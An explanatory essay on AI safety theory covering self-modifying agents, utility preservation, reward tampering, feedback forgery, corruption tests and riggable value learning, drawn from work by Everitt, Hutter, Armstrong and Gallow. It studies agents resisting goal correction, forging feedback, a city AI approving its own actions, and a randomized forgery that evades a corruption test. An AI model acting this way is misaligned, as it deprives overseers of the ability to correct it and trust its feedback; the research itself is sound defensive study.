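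If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it makes only harmless modifications, meaning that every later action is still optimal by its original utility function, whatever it observes. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers adopting a next policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. Because the agent's belief gives every observation a positive probability, adopting that policy would lower its expected utility by the original function, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

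Such an agent protects how it will act, not the text of its utility function. It may therefore adopt faster code that makes the same choices, or a policy that would act badly only in situations it will never reach. It may also remove something its designers wanted. For example, occasionally trying random actions makes an agent less likely to get stuck with wrong beliefs about the world, but these actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. For the same reason, it may switch off a process that teaches it new values or resist designers who want to correct its goal.

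The table shows three offers made to each kind of fruit robot. A robot with nothing to gain from picking fruit is assumed to do nothing. In each cell, the first figure is the value of keeping the present function and the second is the value of accepting the replacement.

| Replacement function | Realistic robot | Ignorant robot | Hedonistic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per apple, 0.6 per pear | 6 and 4: avoids it | 6 and 6: indifferent | 6 and 6: indifferent |
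| 10 whatever happens | 6 and 0: avoids it | 6 and 6: indifferent | 6 and 10: wants it |
| 0.55 per apple, 0.45 per pear | 6 and 6: indifferent | 6 and 6: indifferent | 6 and 5.5: avoids it |

Testing with a single offer can therefore give the wrong result. A tester who tried only the small adjustment in the last row would conclude that the hedonistic robot protects its utility function and the realistic one does not.

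### Why "all optimal policies" is better than "some optimal policy"

Hibbard's proposition is weak because optimal policies can tie, so knowing that a safe one exists doesn't let a designer predict which policy the agent will pick. The ignorant robot has an optimal policy that refuses to swap its scores and picks 10 apples, so Hibbard's conclusion is true of it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that the conclusion holds for ignorant agents in general. But the robot has another policy, equally good by its own calculation, that accepts the swap. If it chooses that one, it ends up with 10 pears, worth 4 by its original scores.

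The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. A harmful modification never ties with the best choice, as in the first two rows of the table, so the agent can break any tie harmlessly. According to the paper, this matters because a designer needs to know that the agent will not make harmful modifications, and Hibbard had shown only that it can avoid them.

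### Two ways to predict one's own later actions

Realistic planning is TI-considering and ignorant planning is TI-ignoring, and the same difference arises when an agent's utility function changes for reasons other than self-modification. The notation do(X = x), from the study of causation, means setting X to x from outside and letting everything else follow from its usual causes. Let π(t) be the policy in force at step t. A TI-considering agent picks the policy π that maximises

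E[u(t)(h) | do(π(t) = π)],

while a TI-ignoring agent picks the π that maximises

E[u(t)(h) | do(π(t) = π(t+1) = π(t+2) = … = π)].

The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents both score complete histories with the present utility function u(t). The TI-considering agent sets only its present policy. Its later policies follow from the utility functions it will have by then, so if it accepts swapped scores now, it predicts that it will pick pears. The TI-ignoring agent calculates as if it could set all its later policies now, so it predicts that it will pick apples. The two predictions are the same when the agent's later policies will be optimal under u(t) anyway.

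A TI-ignoring agent can have an accurate model of how its software works, and even answer correctly when someone asks what it will do after a swap, while its planner still maximises the second expression. Some designers want this. Everitt and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt, which plan without considering how an interruption would affect their later behaviour. TI-ignoring planning can also be simpler to program, because the agent does not have to predict what it will do under a different reward function. However, the agent optimises for a future that may never happen, which may limit how developers can train it.

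Developers may end up with TI-considering or TI-ignoring planning without having chosen it. Two common learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, both estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. SARSA bases its estimate on the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and that methods like Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

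### Protecting the utility function but rewriting the reward function

An agent can pass the test for its utility function and still have reason to tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function has two parameters, the value of a rock and the value of a diamond, and the agent can switch each between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. An agent whose utility function is the sum of the rewards it receives sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything, without changing its utility function. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, while the user's intended reward function would give 0.

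The same thing happens if a device on the fruit robot's basket sends a signal of 0.6 for each apple and 0.4 for each pear, and the robot's utility function adds up the signals. Suppose the robot is TI-considering, and someone offers to change its utility function so that it tries to collect pears and ignores the signals. The robot expects signals worth 4 after the change instead of 6, so it would give up signals worth up to 2 to avoid it. Then someone offers to change the device so that it sends 1 for every fruit. The robot now expects signals worth 10 instead of 6, so it would give up signals worth up to 4 to get the change. Afterward, it would try to stop anyone from repairing the device.

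A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives won't replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because its later self would stop trying to win. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues concede that it may still alter the chess program to report rewards for games it has not won, which the 2016 theorem does not rule out.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a general version of this problem, in which an agent may have access to a "delusion box" that rewrites its observations. In their argument, as Hibbard reports it, P is the agent's probability that the box exists and r is the agent's average reward when it doesn't use the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, because the box would give a constant reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Trying to use the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71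 when r is 0.6. By exploring, the agent can become almost certain that the box exists.

Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and calculate utility from the state of that model. He compares this to judging that his dogs are content in the kitchen when he can neither see nor hear them. A robot designed this way would score the fruit it believes is in the basket, so a false signal would not raise its score unless the signal also corrupted the robot's beliefs. Hibbard supports the remedy with two examples, but admits that they do not prove it works for a broad class of agents.

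### Neither property guarantees the other

Time-consistency and utility preservation are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because a fixed utility function helps with both. An agent can have both, only one, or neither, even if it learns nothing about what to value.

| | Protects its utility function | Does not protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Fixed function, TI-considering, and nobody can force a change | Fixed function, TI-ignoring, and the only available change makes all histories score the same |
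| Not time-consistent | Drifting discount weights, TI-considering | Drifting discount weights, TI-ignoring |

A TI-considering robot with a fixed function is both utility-preserving and time-consistent. It would accept a loss to avoid having its scores swapped, and its plans remain optimal as long as it keeps the function.

An agent can be time-consistent without protecting its utility function. Suppose the orchard has a switch that gives the robot a score of 10 whatever happens, and the robot's function can't be altered in any other way. A TI-ignoring robot is indifferent to flipping the switch, since it expects to pick 10 apples either way. If it does flip the switch, every plan scores 10, so the old plan is no worse than any other. The robot therefore passes the test for time-consistency, although it no longer has any reason to pick apples.

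The agent with drifting discount weights from the previous section shows the reverse. Its sophisticated, or TI-considering, version settled for a score of 8, but would score 9 if it could keep today's weights. It would therefore sacrifice up to 1 point to protect its present utility function from the drift built into its design. If it has no way to protect it, it fails the time-consistency test. The naive, or TI-ignoring, version expects 9 whether or not its weights will drift, so it sacrifices nothing for protection and later abandons its plan.

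An agent may also want to protect its utility function but be unable to. If a technician can swap the robot's scores at noon whatever the robot does, the robot will abandon its apples at noon, even though it may have strongly preferred to prevent the swap.

### When changing the reward function pays

Everitt and colleagues looked for other reasons an agent might have to influence its reward function. They drew diagrams with an arrow wherever one thing may causally affect another. If an agent can gain by influencing something, there must be a path of arrows from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For a TI-considering agent that scores the future with its present reward function, one such path runs from its action through its next reward function, its next action and the state of the world to the reward. This path gives the agent a reason to keep its next action in line with its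 present reward function. To show that the agent has no other reason to influence its reward function, they need three assumptions. Each can fail in ways that make tampering worthwhile, even for an agent that judges everything by its original reward function.

**The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. This no longer holds when others can inspect the function. The 2021 analysis mentions an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a neighbour lends a ladder only to robots that prefer pears, and the fruit robot has time to pick 16 fruits with a ladder. After swapping its scores, it would pick 16 pears, worth 6.4 by its present function. That is more than 10 apples are worth, so the robot accepts the swap.

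**The reward function is uninformative.** The agent learns nothing from it about how the world will respond. This condition can fail when people react to a change in the reward function. Suppose again that the apple tree is bare with probability 0.3, but the robot can't check, so going straight to the tree is worth 4.2. If the robot scrambles its reward function, the owner will come over, restore it and mention which tree has fruit. This takes as long as picking one fruit, which leaves time to pick 9 from the right tree. The robot then expects 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 4.86, so it scrambles its reward function to get the information. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this incentive, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions.

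**The reward function is state-based.** It scores the state of the world, regardless of which reward function the agent has at the time. Suppose instead that the robot's present function adds a bonus of 0.3 for each fruit it picks while its scores favour pears. Ten pears after a swap are then worth 10 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 7, which is more than 6, so the robot wants the swap. A designer could similarly add a penalty to discourage all self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues advise against this, because a realistic agent avoids harmful changes without a penalty, and a penalty that still allows useful changes, such as faster code, may be hard to write.

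If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. In their method, a missing path shows that an incentive is absent, but a path does not prove that one exists, because the effect along it may be zero.

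### Agents that plan almost perfectly

The guarantee for realistic agents assumes exact optimisation, which no practical planner achieves. Even a small tolerance for error can be dangerous in an agent that can rewrite itself. Jakub Tetek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak have studied boundedly rational agents that can modify themselves, and a short calculation shows why such agents are a concern.

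Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the best possible discounted total is 10. The agent accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best, a tolerance of one per cent. Someone offers it a new utility function under which it would act exactly as before for 44 steps, and from then on earn nothing by the old function. The discounted loss is at most 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097. This is within the tolerance, so the agent may accept.

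With the new function, the agent has lost all the value it could still have gained at step 44, up to the full 10, whereas without it the agent would still have chosen a plan within 0.1 of the best from there. A tolerance of ε today allows a loss of ε/γ^k as measured k steps later, which grows exponentially with k until there is nothing more to lose. An agent that cannot rewrite itself can later correct its small mistakes by its original utility function, but this agent has replaced that function. Designers who rely on an agent's own interest in protecting its utility function therefore need to know how it treats losses in the distant future.

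### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's final goals are. They argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

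Suppose the fruit robot's goal is to pick apples. In the morning it accepts a change that will switch its goal to picking pears from noon, and it spends the afternoon picking pears. In the morning it still has its old goal but has not yet failed to achieve it, and in the afternoon it is doing what its new goal requires. So there seems to be no moment at which the robot fails at a goal it has.

The natural reply is that the robot goes wrong in the morning, when it agrees to the change. It wants apples, but it picks the option that it knows leads to pears. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function, and can predict that an action will alter that function, will never choose that action. For the robot, keeping its goal is a means of getting apples, just as keeping the ladder is.

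A defender of Southan and colleagues could answer that a goal differs from a ladder, because a robot that throws away its ladder spends the afternoon wanting apples it can't reach, while a robot that throws away its goal has no unsatisfied want. That difference is real, but it matters only if means-rationality is about avoiding failure when it happens. On the more usual view, means-rationality is about choosing suitable means at the time of choice, so the robot's decision in the morning is a mistake whatever it wants in the afternoon. The reply to Southan and colleagues therefore seems stronger than this objection, at least for goals about how the future as a whole should go. The objection has more force for a goal like "pick apples for as long as I want apples", because a robot that stops wanting apples leaves nothing undone. A utility function for such a goal would break the third assumption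 above, since its scores depend on which function the agent has.

The dispute over whether rationality requires agents to plan by their present utility function matters less than it might seem for predicting a particular system. The theorem about realistic agents shows that an agent will avoid harmful changes if it maximises its present utility function with correct foresight, whether or not rationality requires it to plan this way. A proof that rationality does require this would not show that a given robot complies. The offer test can show whether that robot does, because it uses the robot's own way of scoring plans.

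The objection is a bigger problem for Omohundro and Bostrom, who make claims about intelligent agents in general. If Southan and colleagues are right, those claims need a premise about what kinds of planners people will build. That premise could well be true, because developers want systems that finish long tasks, and one way to get them is to build planners that foresee their own later actions and score the whole future with their present utility function.

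Other recent work finds further gaps in the general claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the similar argument that agents will resist shutdown. It points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, so the argument needs assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. The same applies to protecting a utility function. If the fruit robot also values the user's approval, and gets approval worth 2.5 for accepting the swap, accepting is worth 6.5 and refusing is worth 6. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis also requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The offer test assumes that an option promotes a goal if it raises expected utility, but other accounts are possible.

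### How often would a random goal favour keeping itself?

Gallow draws agents' goals at random to avoid assuming which goals they have. Each outcome is equally likely to suit the agent, and knowing how much it likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. In a single choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so randomness alone creates no bias towards self-protection.

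A bias towards keeping desires appears when the agent has a later choice to make. In Gallow's example, the agent first decides whether to keep its desires and then picks A or B. If it changes its desires, it will pick B. Suppose at first that it cares only about getting A or B. Half of all random agents prefer A, so they want to keep their desires in order to pick it. The other half prefer B, which they will get either way, so they are indifferent.

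Gallow then lets the agent also care about whether its desires have changed. The agent compares "changed, with B" against the better of "unchanged, with A" and "unchanged, with B". He shows that it is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. With n outcomes to choose from instead of two, the probability is n/(n + 1), or about 91 per cent for ten outcomes. An agent with more to decide later usually gains more from keeping its present desires.

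The remaining third of agents in the two-outcome case would rather change, because their goals are partly about their own desires. Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume that agents have no such goals, which is why they can prove that every optimal agent avoids harmful changes, while Gallow finds only a tendency to avoid them.

Gallow's result applies to sophisticated choosers. A resolute chooser has much less need to protect its desires, because its original plan already controls its later actions. Even a sophisticated agent should sometimes give up its goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want to press the other. It can keep its goal forever only by never pressing the left button, and then it would never do what it wants.

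Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he does not think that it makes catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. One reader objected that his models leave out actions that would put an agent in a better position later, such as gaining resources or improving technology. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps and expected that most random goals there would favour gaining control early. Gallow replied that he didn't know whether they would. More plans begin with such actions, which favours them, but their results are less predictable, which counts against them. His finding about desires is also limited, because he assigned probabilities to the goals an agent might have but not to the decisions it might face. He can say that keeping one's desires is the likelier choice in many decisions, but not how often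 agents will face such decisions.

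## Scoring plans with what the predictor will say later

An agent that scores its plans with its current predictor may drop those plans when new data arrive. To avoid this, designers can have the agent simulate each possible future, including the feedback people would give in it, and score that future as the predictor would after learning from the feedback. Everitt and Hutter call this a *dynamic reward function*.

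Let D be the data so far and d the further data that arrive in a simulated history h. A *stationary* reward function, which uses today's predictor, gives h the score RP(h | D). A dynamic reward function gives it the score

RP(h | D, d).

If rewards add up over time, the reward for each step comes from the predictor as it will be at that step.

Scoring plans with the predictor's later output lets the agent use what it knows about people before the predictor has learned it. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that knows people object to stealing, but whose predictor hasn't learned this yet. With a stationary reward function, the agent will probably steal until someone corrects it. If the reward function is dynamic, the agent expects the correction to lower the stealing plan's score, so it may never steal.

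Developers can end up with something close to a dynamic reward function without choosing it. A *model-free* agent learns how much reward its actions tend to bring, without building an explicit model of the world. At each step, its reward comes from the predictor as trained up to that point. According to Everitt and Hutter, such an agent optimises something closer to the dynamic function than to the alternatives.

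### Why new data no longer upset the plan

Count the feedback as part of the history, along with the actions and observations, and let D(h) be all the data in a complete history h. The agent's utility function is then

u(h) = RP(h | D(h)).

Early on, the agent has to simulate most of D(h), whereas later it has already received most of that data. But u gives h the same score at every step, as long as the procedure for training the predictor stays the same. By the argument from the law of total expectation, an agent with a fixed utility function is time-consistent, so its best plan remains optimal as the feedback comes in.

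Suppose the fruit robot plans to ask the user and then pick whichever fruit the user names. If the user says "pears", an apple's score falls from 0.6 to 0 and a pear's score rises from 0.4 to 1. The robot then picks 8 pears, as planned. The rule for turning feedback into scores stays the same even though the scores change.

The agent also has a reason to protect that rule. Suppose for now that the robot can't forge feedback, so its best plan is to ask, which is worth 8. Someone offers to freeze its predictor so that it stops learning. A TI-considering robot foresees that it would then pick 10 apples at once, which its present rule scores at 6, so it would give up as much as 2 to keep learning. If someone instead offers to swap in a predictor that reads every answer backwards, the robot foresees that it would ask and then pick 8 of the wrong fruit, so it would give up as much as 8 to avoid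 the change. But it has no reason to block an honest answer from the user, because the answer is only an input to the rule.

Everitt and Hutter argue, but don't prove, that agents of this kind are time-consistent and can protect their utility functions without resisting further learning. Their theorems about learned reward functions all concern corrupted data. The argument above supplies the missing proof for time-consistency. For utility preservation, the 2016 theorem about realistic agents applies under the same assumptions as before, because the utility function here is also fixed.

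Both arguments assume that the training procedure stays fixed. An engineer who repairs a fault in the procedure changes the agent's utility function, so the agent has a reason to resist. Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem with upgrades. An agent that improves itself would probably increase its own intelligence but leave the predictor unchanged, and might eventually be able to outwit the predictor easily.

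### Why forging feedback pays

With a naive predictor, which takes every entry at face value, the fruit robot's best plan is to forge feedback. If it starts picking at once, it collects 10 apples at 0.6 each and scores 6. If it asks, it picks 8 of the right fruit and scores 8. If it writes "apples" into the feedback data, every apple scores 1 from then on, so its 9 apples score 9. But the user wants apples with probability 0.6, so the forgery is worth only 5.4 to the user on average, while asking is worth 8.

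This robot passes both tests. It is time-consistent because picking apples is still its best plan after the forgery. It hasn't altered the rule that turns data into scores, and it would give something up to protect that rule. Its fault is that it has an incentive to corrupt its data, which neither test detects.

Everitt and Hutter describe the same fault on a larger scale. In their example, a city puts an AI system in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and the system learns what residents want from a web form. While testing improvements to the form, it discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves all of its own actions, including the approvals themselves, and the residents' views count for less and less.

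They also give a formal example (Example 32 of their report), in which the predictor is a lookup table. Each entry pairs a history with its reward. For a history in the table, the predictor returns the latest reward on record, and for any other history it returns the average of all the entries. The true reward is always below 1/2. Everitt and Hutter compare two policies that take the same actions and see the same observations. The honest policy leaves the data alone, so its discounted total is at most

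1/2 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + … = 1/(2(1 − γ)).

The corrupt policy adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1, so its total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the honest policy scores at most 5 and the corrupt one scores 10. The agent therefore prefers the corrupt policy, even though both do the same things in the world except for the entries in the table.

A lookup table is unusually easy to mislead. Everitt and Hutter expect that a better predictor would often penalize forgery at first, but that a long, systematic campaign of false data would eventually mislead most practical predictors. Whether such a campaign benefits the agent depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per step, and that a forger earns nothing for n steps and then 1 per step forever. With discount factor γ, the forger's total is 2γⁿ times the honest total. Forging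 therefore earns more when n is at most 6 for γ = 0.9, and when n is at most 68 for γ = 0.99.

Designers could therefore make the agent more short-sighted or the predictor slower to learn. But the first change would take away the agent's ability to plan for the long term, and the second would weaken a useful safeguard. Feedback from people can also correct errors the predictor learned from misleading observations, and this takes longer when the predictor learns slowly.

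### Treating the true reward as an unknown fact

A better remedy is to remove the separation between the agent and its predictor. Everitt and Hutter propose an *integrated Bayesian* predictor. The agent assumes that there is a true reward function r, which it doesn't know, and it uses a single belief P both to predict the world and to judge what r is. It scores a history by averaging over the candidates:

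RP(h | D) = Σ P(r | h, D) · r(h).

Such an agent can't expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction. Take any policy π, and let the sum below run over all the complete histories, data included, that π may lead to. Then

Σ P(h | π) · P(r | h) = Σ P(r, h | π) = P(r | π) = P(r).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways in which r could be true. The last step holds because r is already settled, so the choice of policy doesn't change it. So the agent's average future belief in r equals its present belief, whatever it plans to do. It can expect to become more certain, but not of "apples" in particular.

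If the fruit robot asks, it has a 0.6 chance of becoming certain that the answer is "apples" and a 0.4 chance of becoming certain that it isn't, so the probability it will give "apples" averages 0.6. If it forges the entry, it knows that the entry would read "apples" whatever the user wants, so the entry is no evidence and its belief stays at 0.6. Nine apples are then worth 5.4, less than the 6 it would get by starting at once. Asking is still worth 8, because the robot will pick the right fruit after either answer, so it asks.

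The agent asks only because it is unsure enough. If it gave "apples" a probability p above 0.8, it would score more by starting at once (10p) than by asking (8).

Everitt and Hutter prove in Theorem 27 that agents with an integrated Bayesian predictor have no *direct* data-corruption incentive, so they never prefer a plan because of the misleading data it produces. If two policies produce different data but the same actions and observations, with the same probabilities under every possible true reward function, the agent values them equally, whether it is TI-considering or TI-ignoring. In the proof, the score of a history depends on its actions, its observations and r, and summing over the data eliminates them.

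The condition on the two policies is restrictive, and Everitt and Hutter call the set-up "somewhat contrived". A robot that asks can adapt its picking to what the user wants, while a robot that forges can't. Their actions depend on the true reward function in different ways, so the theorem doesn't cover the choice between them. Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent will generally prefer the more informative data, and that honest plans often, but not necessarily always, produce it.

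The theorem also does not rule out *indirect* incentives, where the agent prefers a data-corrupting plan for some other reason. Suppose that writing the false entry also let the robot use a faster picking routine, giving it time to pick 14 fruits. Forging would then be worth 14 × 0.6 = 8.4, and the robot would forge the entry even though it gained nothing from the false data.

### Earlier value learners

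Daniel Dewey proposed a similar agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011) because he thought that agents that simply maximise rewards would not pursue human goals. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on its history. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent examines every possible future and weights the utility functions by the probabilities they would have *if that future came about*. This dynamic scoring doesn't guarantee honest learning. If a forged entry can raise the probability of "apples" to 1, Dewey's agent has the same reason to forge it as the fruit robot with its naive predictor. The integrated Bayesian design also requires these probabilities to be the agent's own beliefs about a fact it can't change.

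Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built that requirement into a game between a person and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. A 2018 survey, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports two of the paper's results. The game can be turned into a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. The best solution may also involve active teaching, because a person who performs the task as well as possible, as if alone, may give the robot less useful information than one who acts with the learner in mind.

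Everitt and colleagues call both this game and the integrated Bayesian predictor *direct learning*. They use causal diagrams to show that a direct learning agent's only possible instrumental reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. This result requires the three earlier assumptions (private, uninformative and state-based), adapted to the user's data. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's updates are trustworthy. It would not revise its estimate based on information from an untrustworthy source.

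### Ruling out plans that shift the predictor

Designers often want to keep the predictor as a separate component, because it is easier to build and can work with almost any learning algorithm. In that case the agent's belief P and the predictor's belief Q may differ, and the agent may know how to fool the predictor. Everitt and Hutter suggest a *corruption test* for this situation. For every candidate reward function r, the test compares the predictor's present belief with the belief that the agent expects it to have later under a policy π:

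Q(r | D) and Σ P(d | π) · Q(r | D, d).

The agent may use a policy only if the two are equal for every r. The results for the fruit robot's naive predictor are as follows.

| First move | Present belief in "apples" | Expected later belief | Corruption test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start picking | 0.6 | 0.6 | Passes | 6 |
| Ask the user | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | Passes | 8 |
| Write false feedback | 0.6 | 1 | Fails | 9 |

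The test removes the forgery, and asking is the best of the remaining plans.

However, it checks only averages, and a plan can keep the average right while corrupting the data. Suppose the robot writes its false entry at random, "apples" with probability 0.6 and "pears" with probability 0.4, and then picks whichever fruit it wrote. The expected later belief in "apples" is 0.6, so the plan passes. Every fruit scores 1 after the forgery, so the plan scores 9, which is more than asking scores. But the user gets the wanted fruit with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the plan is worth only 4.68 to them.

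The proof that a corruption test removes the direct data-corruption incentive (Theorem 28) relies on a stricter condition. The expected later belief must equal the present belief *for each sequence of actions and observations separately*. The random forgery fails this condition because knowing that the robot picked apples reveals that its entry was "apples" and that the predictor's belief is now 1. The honest plan fails for the same reason, since the robot picks apples only if the user said "apples". In the proof, every plan that meets the condition gets the score it would have under the predictor's present belief. The theorem therefore protects against forgery by excluding plans that act on what the predictor learns, which are the plans that make asking worthwhile. The looser test allows those plans but has no such guarantee.

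The test can also reject harmless plans. Suppose the robot overhears the user telling a neighbour that they want pears, but the predictor has no record of this. The robot is now certain that the user would answer "pears", so the expected later belief in "apples" after asking is 0, and asking fails. Picking at once passes, so the robot picks 10 apples that it knows the user doesn't want. If the user is going to announce the answer anyway, even picking at once fails, and no honest plan can pass. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may happen when the agent can predict perfectly what the predictor will learn. They suggest comparing the expected later belief with the one expected under some default policy, instead of with the present belief. If the default is to ask, asking passes.

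Smaller disagreements also cause problems. If the robot thinks the user will say "apples" with probability 0.7 while the predictor says 0.6, asking fails a test that requires exact agreement. A designer could allow a margin of 0.1, but then the robot could use that margin to manipulate the predictor. The test also requires the predictor to be a Bayesian reasoner itself, which many practical predictors are not. Everitt and Hutter are unsure whether this design would be easier to build than a fully integrated agent.

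### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The corruption test applies to one policy at a time, but a designer can also ask whether *any* policy could steer what the agent learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when certain agents would manipulate the learning of their own values and described an "indifferent" agent that would not. Armstrong and colleagues later developed a general theory.

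They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. The process is *unriggable* if that average is the same for every policy, from every point the agent might reach. The fruit robot with the naive predictor has a riggable process, because asking gives an average of 0.6 times the "apples" function plus 0.4 times the "pears" function, while forging gives the "apples" function alone.

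A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In direct learning, the agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they do not affect P(R | μ), the probability of reward function R given environment μ.

The child who asks a parent about a career illustrates all three cases. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, it is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of each answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents' answers differ, the child's choice of parent decides its career.

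Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still allow serious manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is equally likely to be the one it wants to win, whether or not it reverses the reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and loses deliberately.

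Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every complete history, and hence the same optimal behaviour. However, the equivalent process may involve reward functions that nobody intended. In the version with coin tosses, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process assigns the child one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The agent's behaviour can therefore be described as honest learning, but what it learns about may not be what the designer wanted.

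Riggable processes can also lead an agent to *sacrifice reward with certainty*, which is a worse problem. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy does this if another policy is sure to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 according to both the banker function and the doctor function. An agent that learns through an unriggable process never sacrifices reward this way. For every riggable process, replacing the reward functions with certain others, and changing nothing else, makes the optimal agent do so. Whether a riggable agent does this therefore depends on which reward functions it is learning about.

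The experimenters tested these ideas with Q-learning in a 4-by-3 grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two, and the experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward function was an even mixture of the banker and doctor functions. The experimenters ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

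- When the mother was sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to visit the mother and then go back for the money, for a total of 9.5. It would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money, but the process gave it the banker function only if it had actually asked.
- When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. It went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its mixed reward function, but −0.1 by the correct one.
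- When the answers were independent coin tosses, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored 5.2 by its own standard and 2.45 by the mother's.
- When the parents always agreed, asking the father was harmless, and the agent's score of 5.2 was correct.

An ordinary algorithm found these strategies without anyone programming it to deceive. But the grid is tiny, and the experimenters built the faulty learning processes in by hand, so the results don't show how often such faults arise in real systems. The second case is especially worrying for designers because the agent only avoided a question whose answer would have lowered its score, without tampering with anything.

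Designers can't easily make a process uninfluenceable after deploying it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### What an honest learner still needs

The integrated Bayesian design removes the motive for forgery but requires a lot of computation. An agent has to consider every candidate reward function along with every possible future, which is often infeasible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to reduce part of this computation. In the single-agent version of the cooperative game, the number of actions to consider grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. Because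 the person already has full information, the paper's method can remove an exponential factor from the calculation and still find the optimal solution. The method also works without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. It can solve larger problems than before, though the ones it solved were still small compared with running a city's services.

The designer also has to give the agent the right beliefs about how feedback depends on the true reward. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. As Everitt and colleagues point out, someone has to specify the *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of feedback for each candidate reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives one possible formula, in which people usually pick the better option, but it describes people's choices, not corrupted data.

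Suppose a software fault writes "apples" into the fruit robot's data three times, and the robot's likelihood treats each entry as the user's own choice, with β = 2. Each entry multiplies the odds of "apples" by about 7.4, so the robot's belief rises from 0.6 to above 0.99. The robot did not plan this error and had no incentive to cause it, but it will now pick apples without asking. A bad prior has a similar effect. A robot that starts out 95 per cent sure of "apples" expects 9.5 from picking them at once, so it never asks, and its apples are worth nothing to a user who wanted pears.

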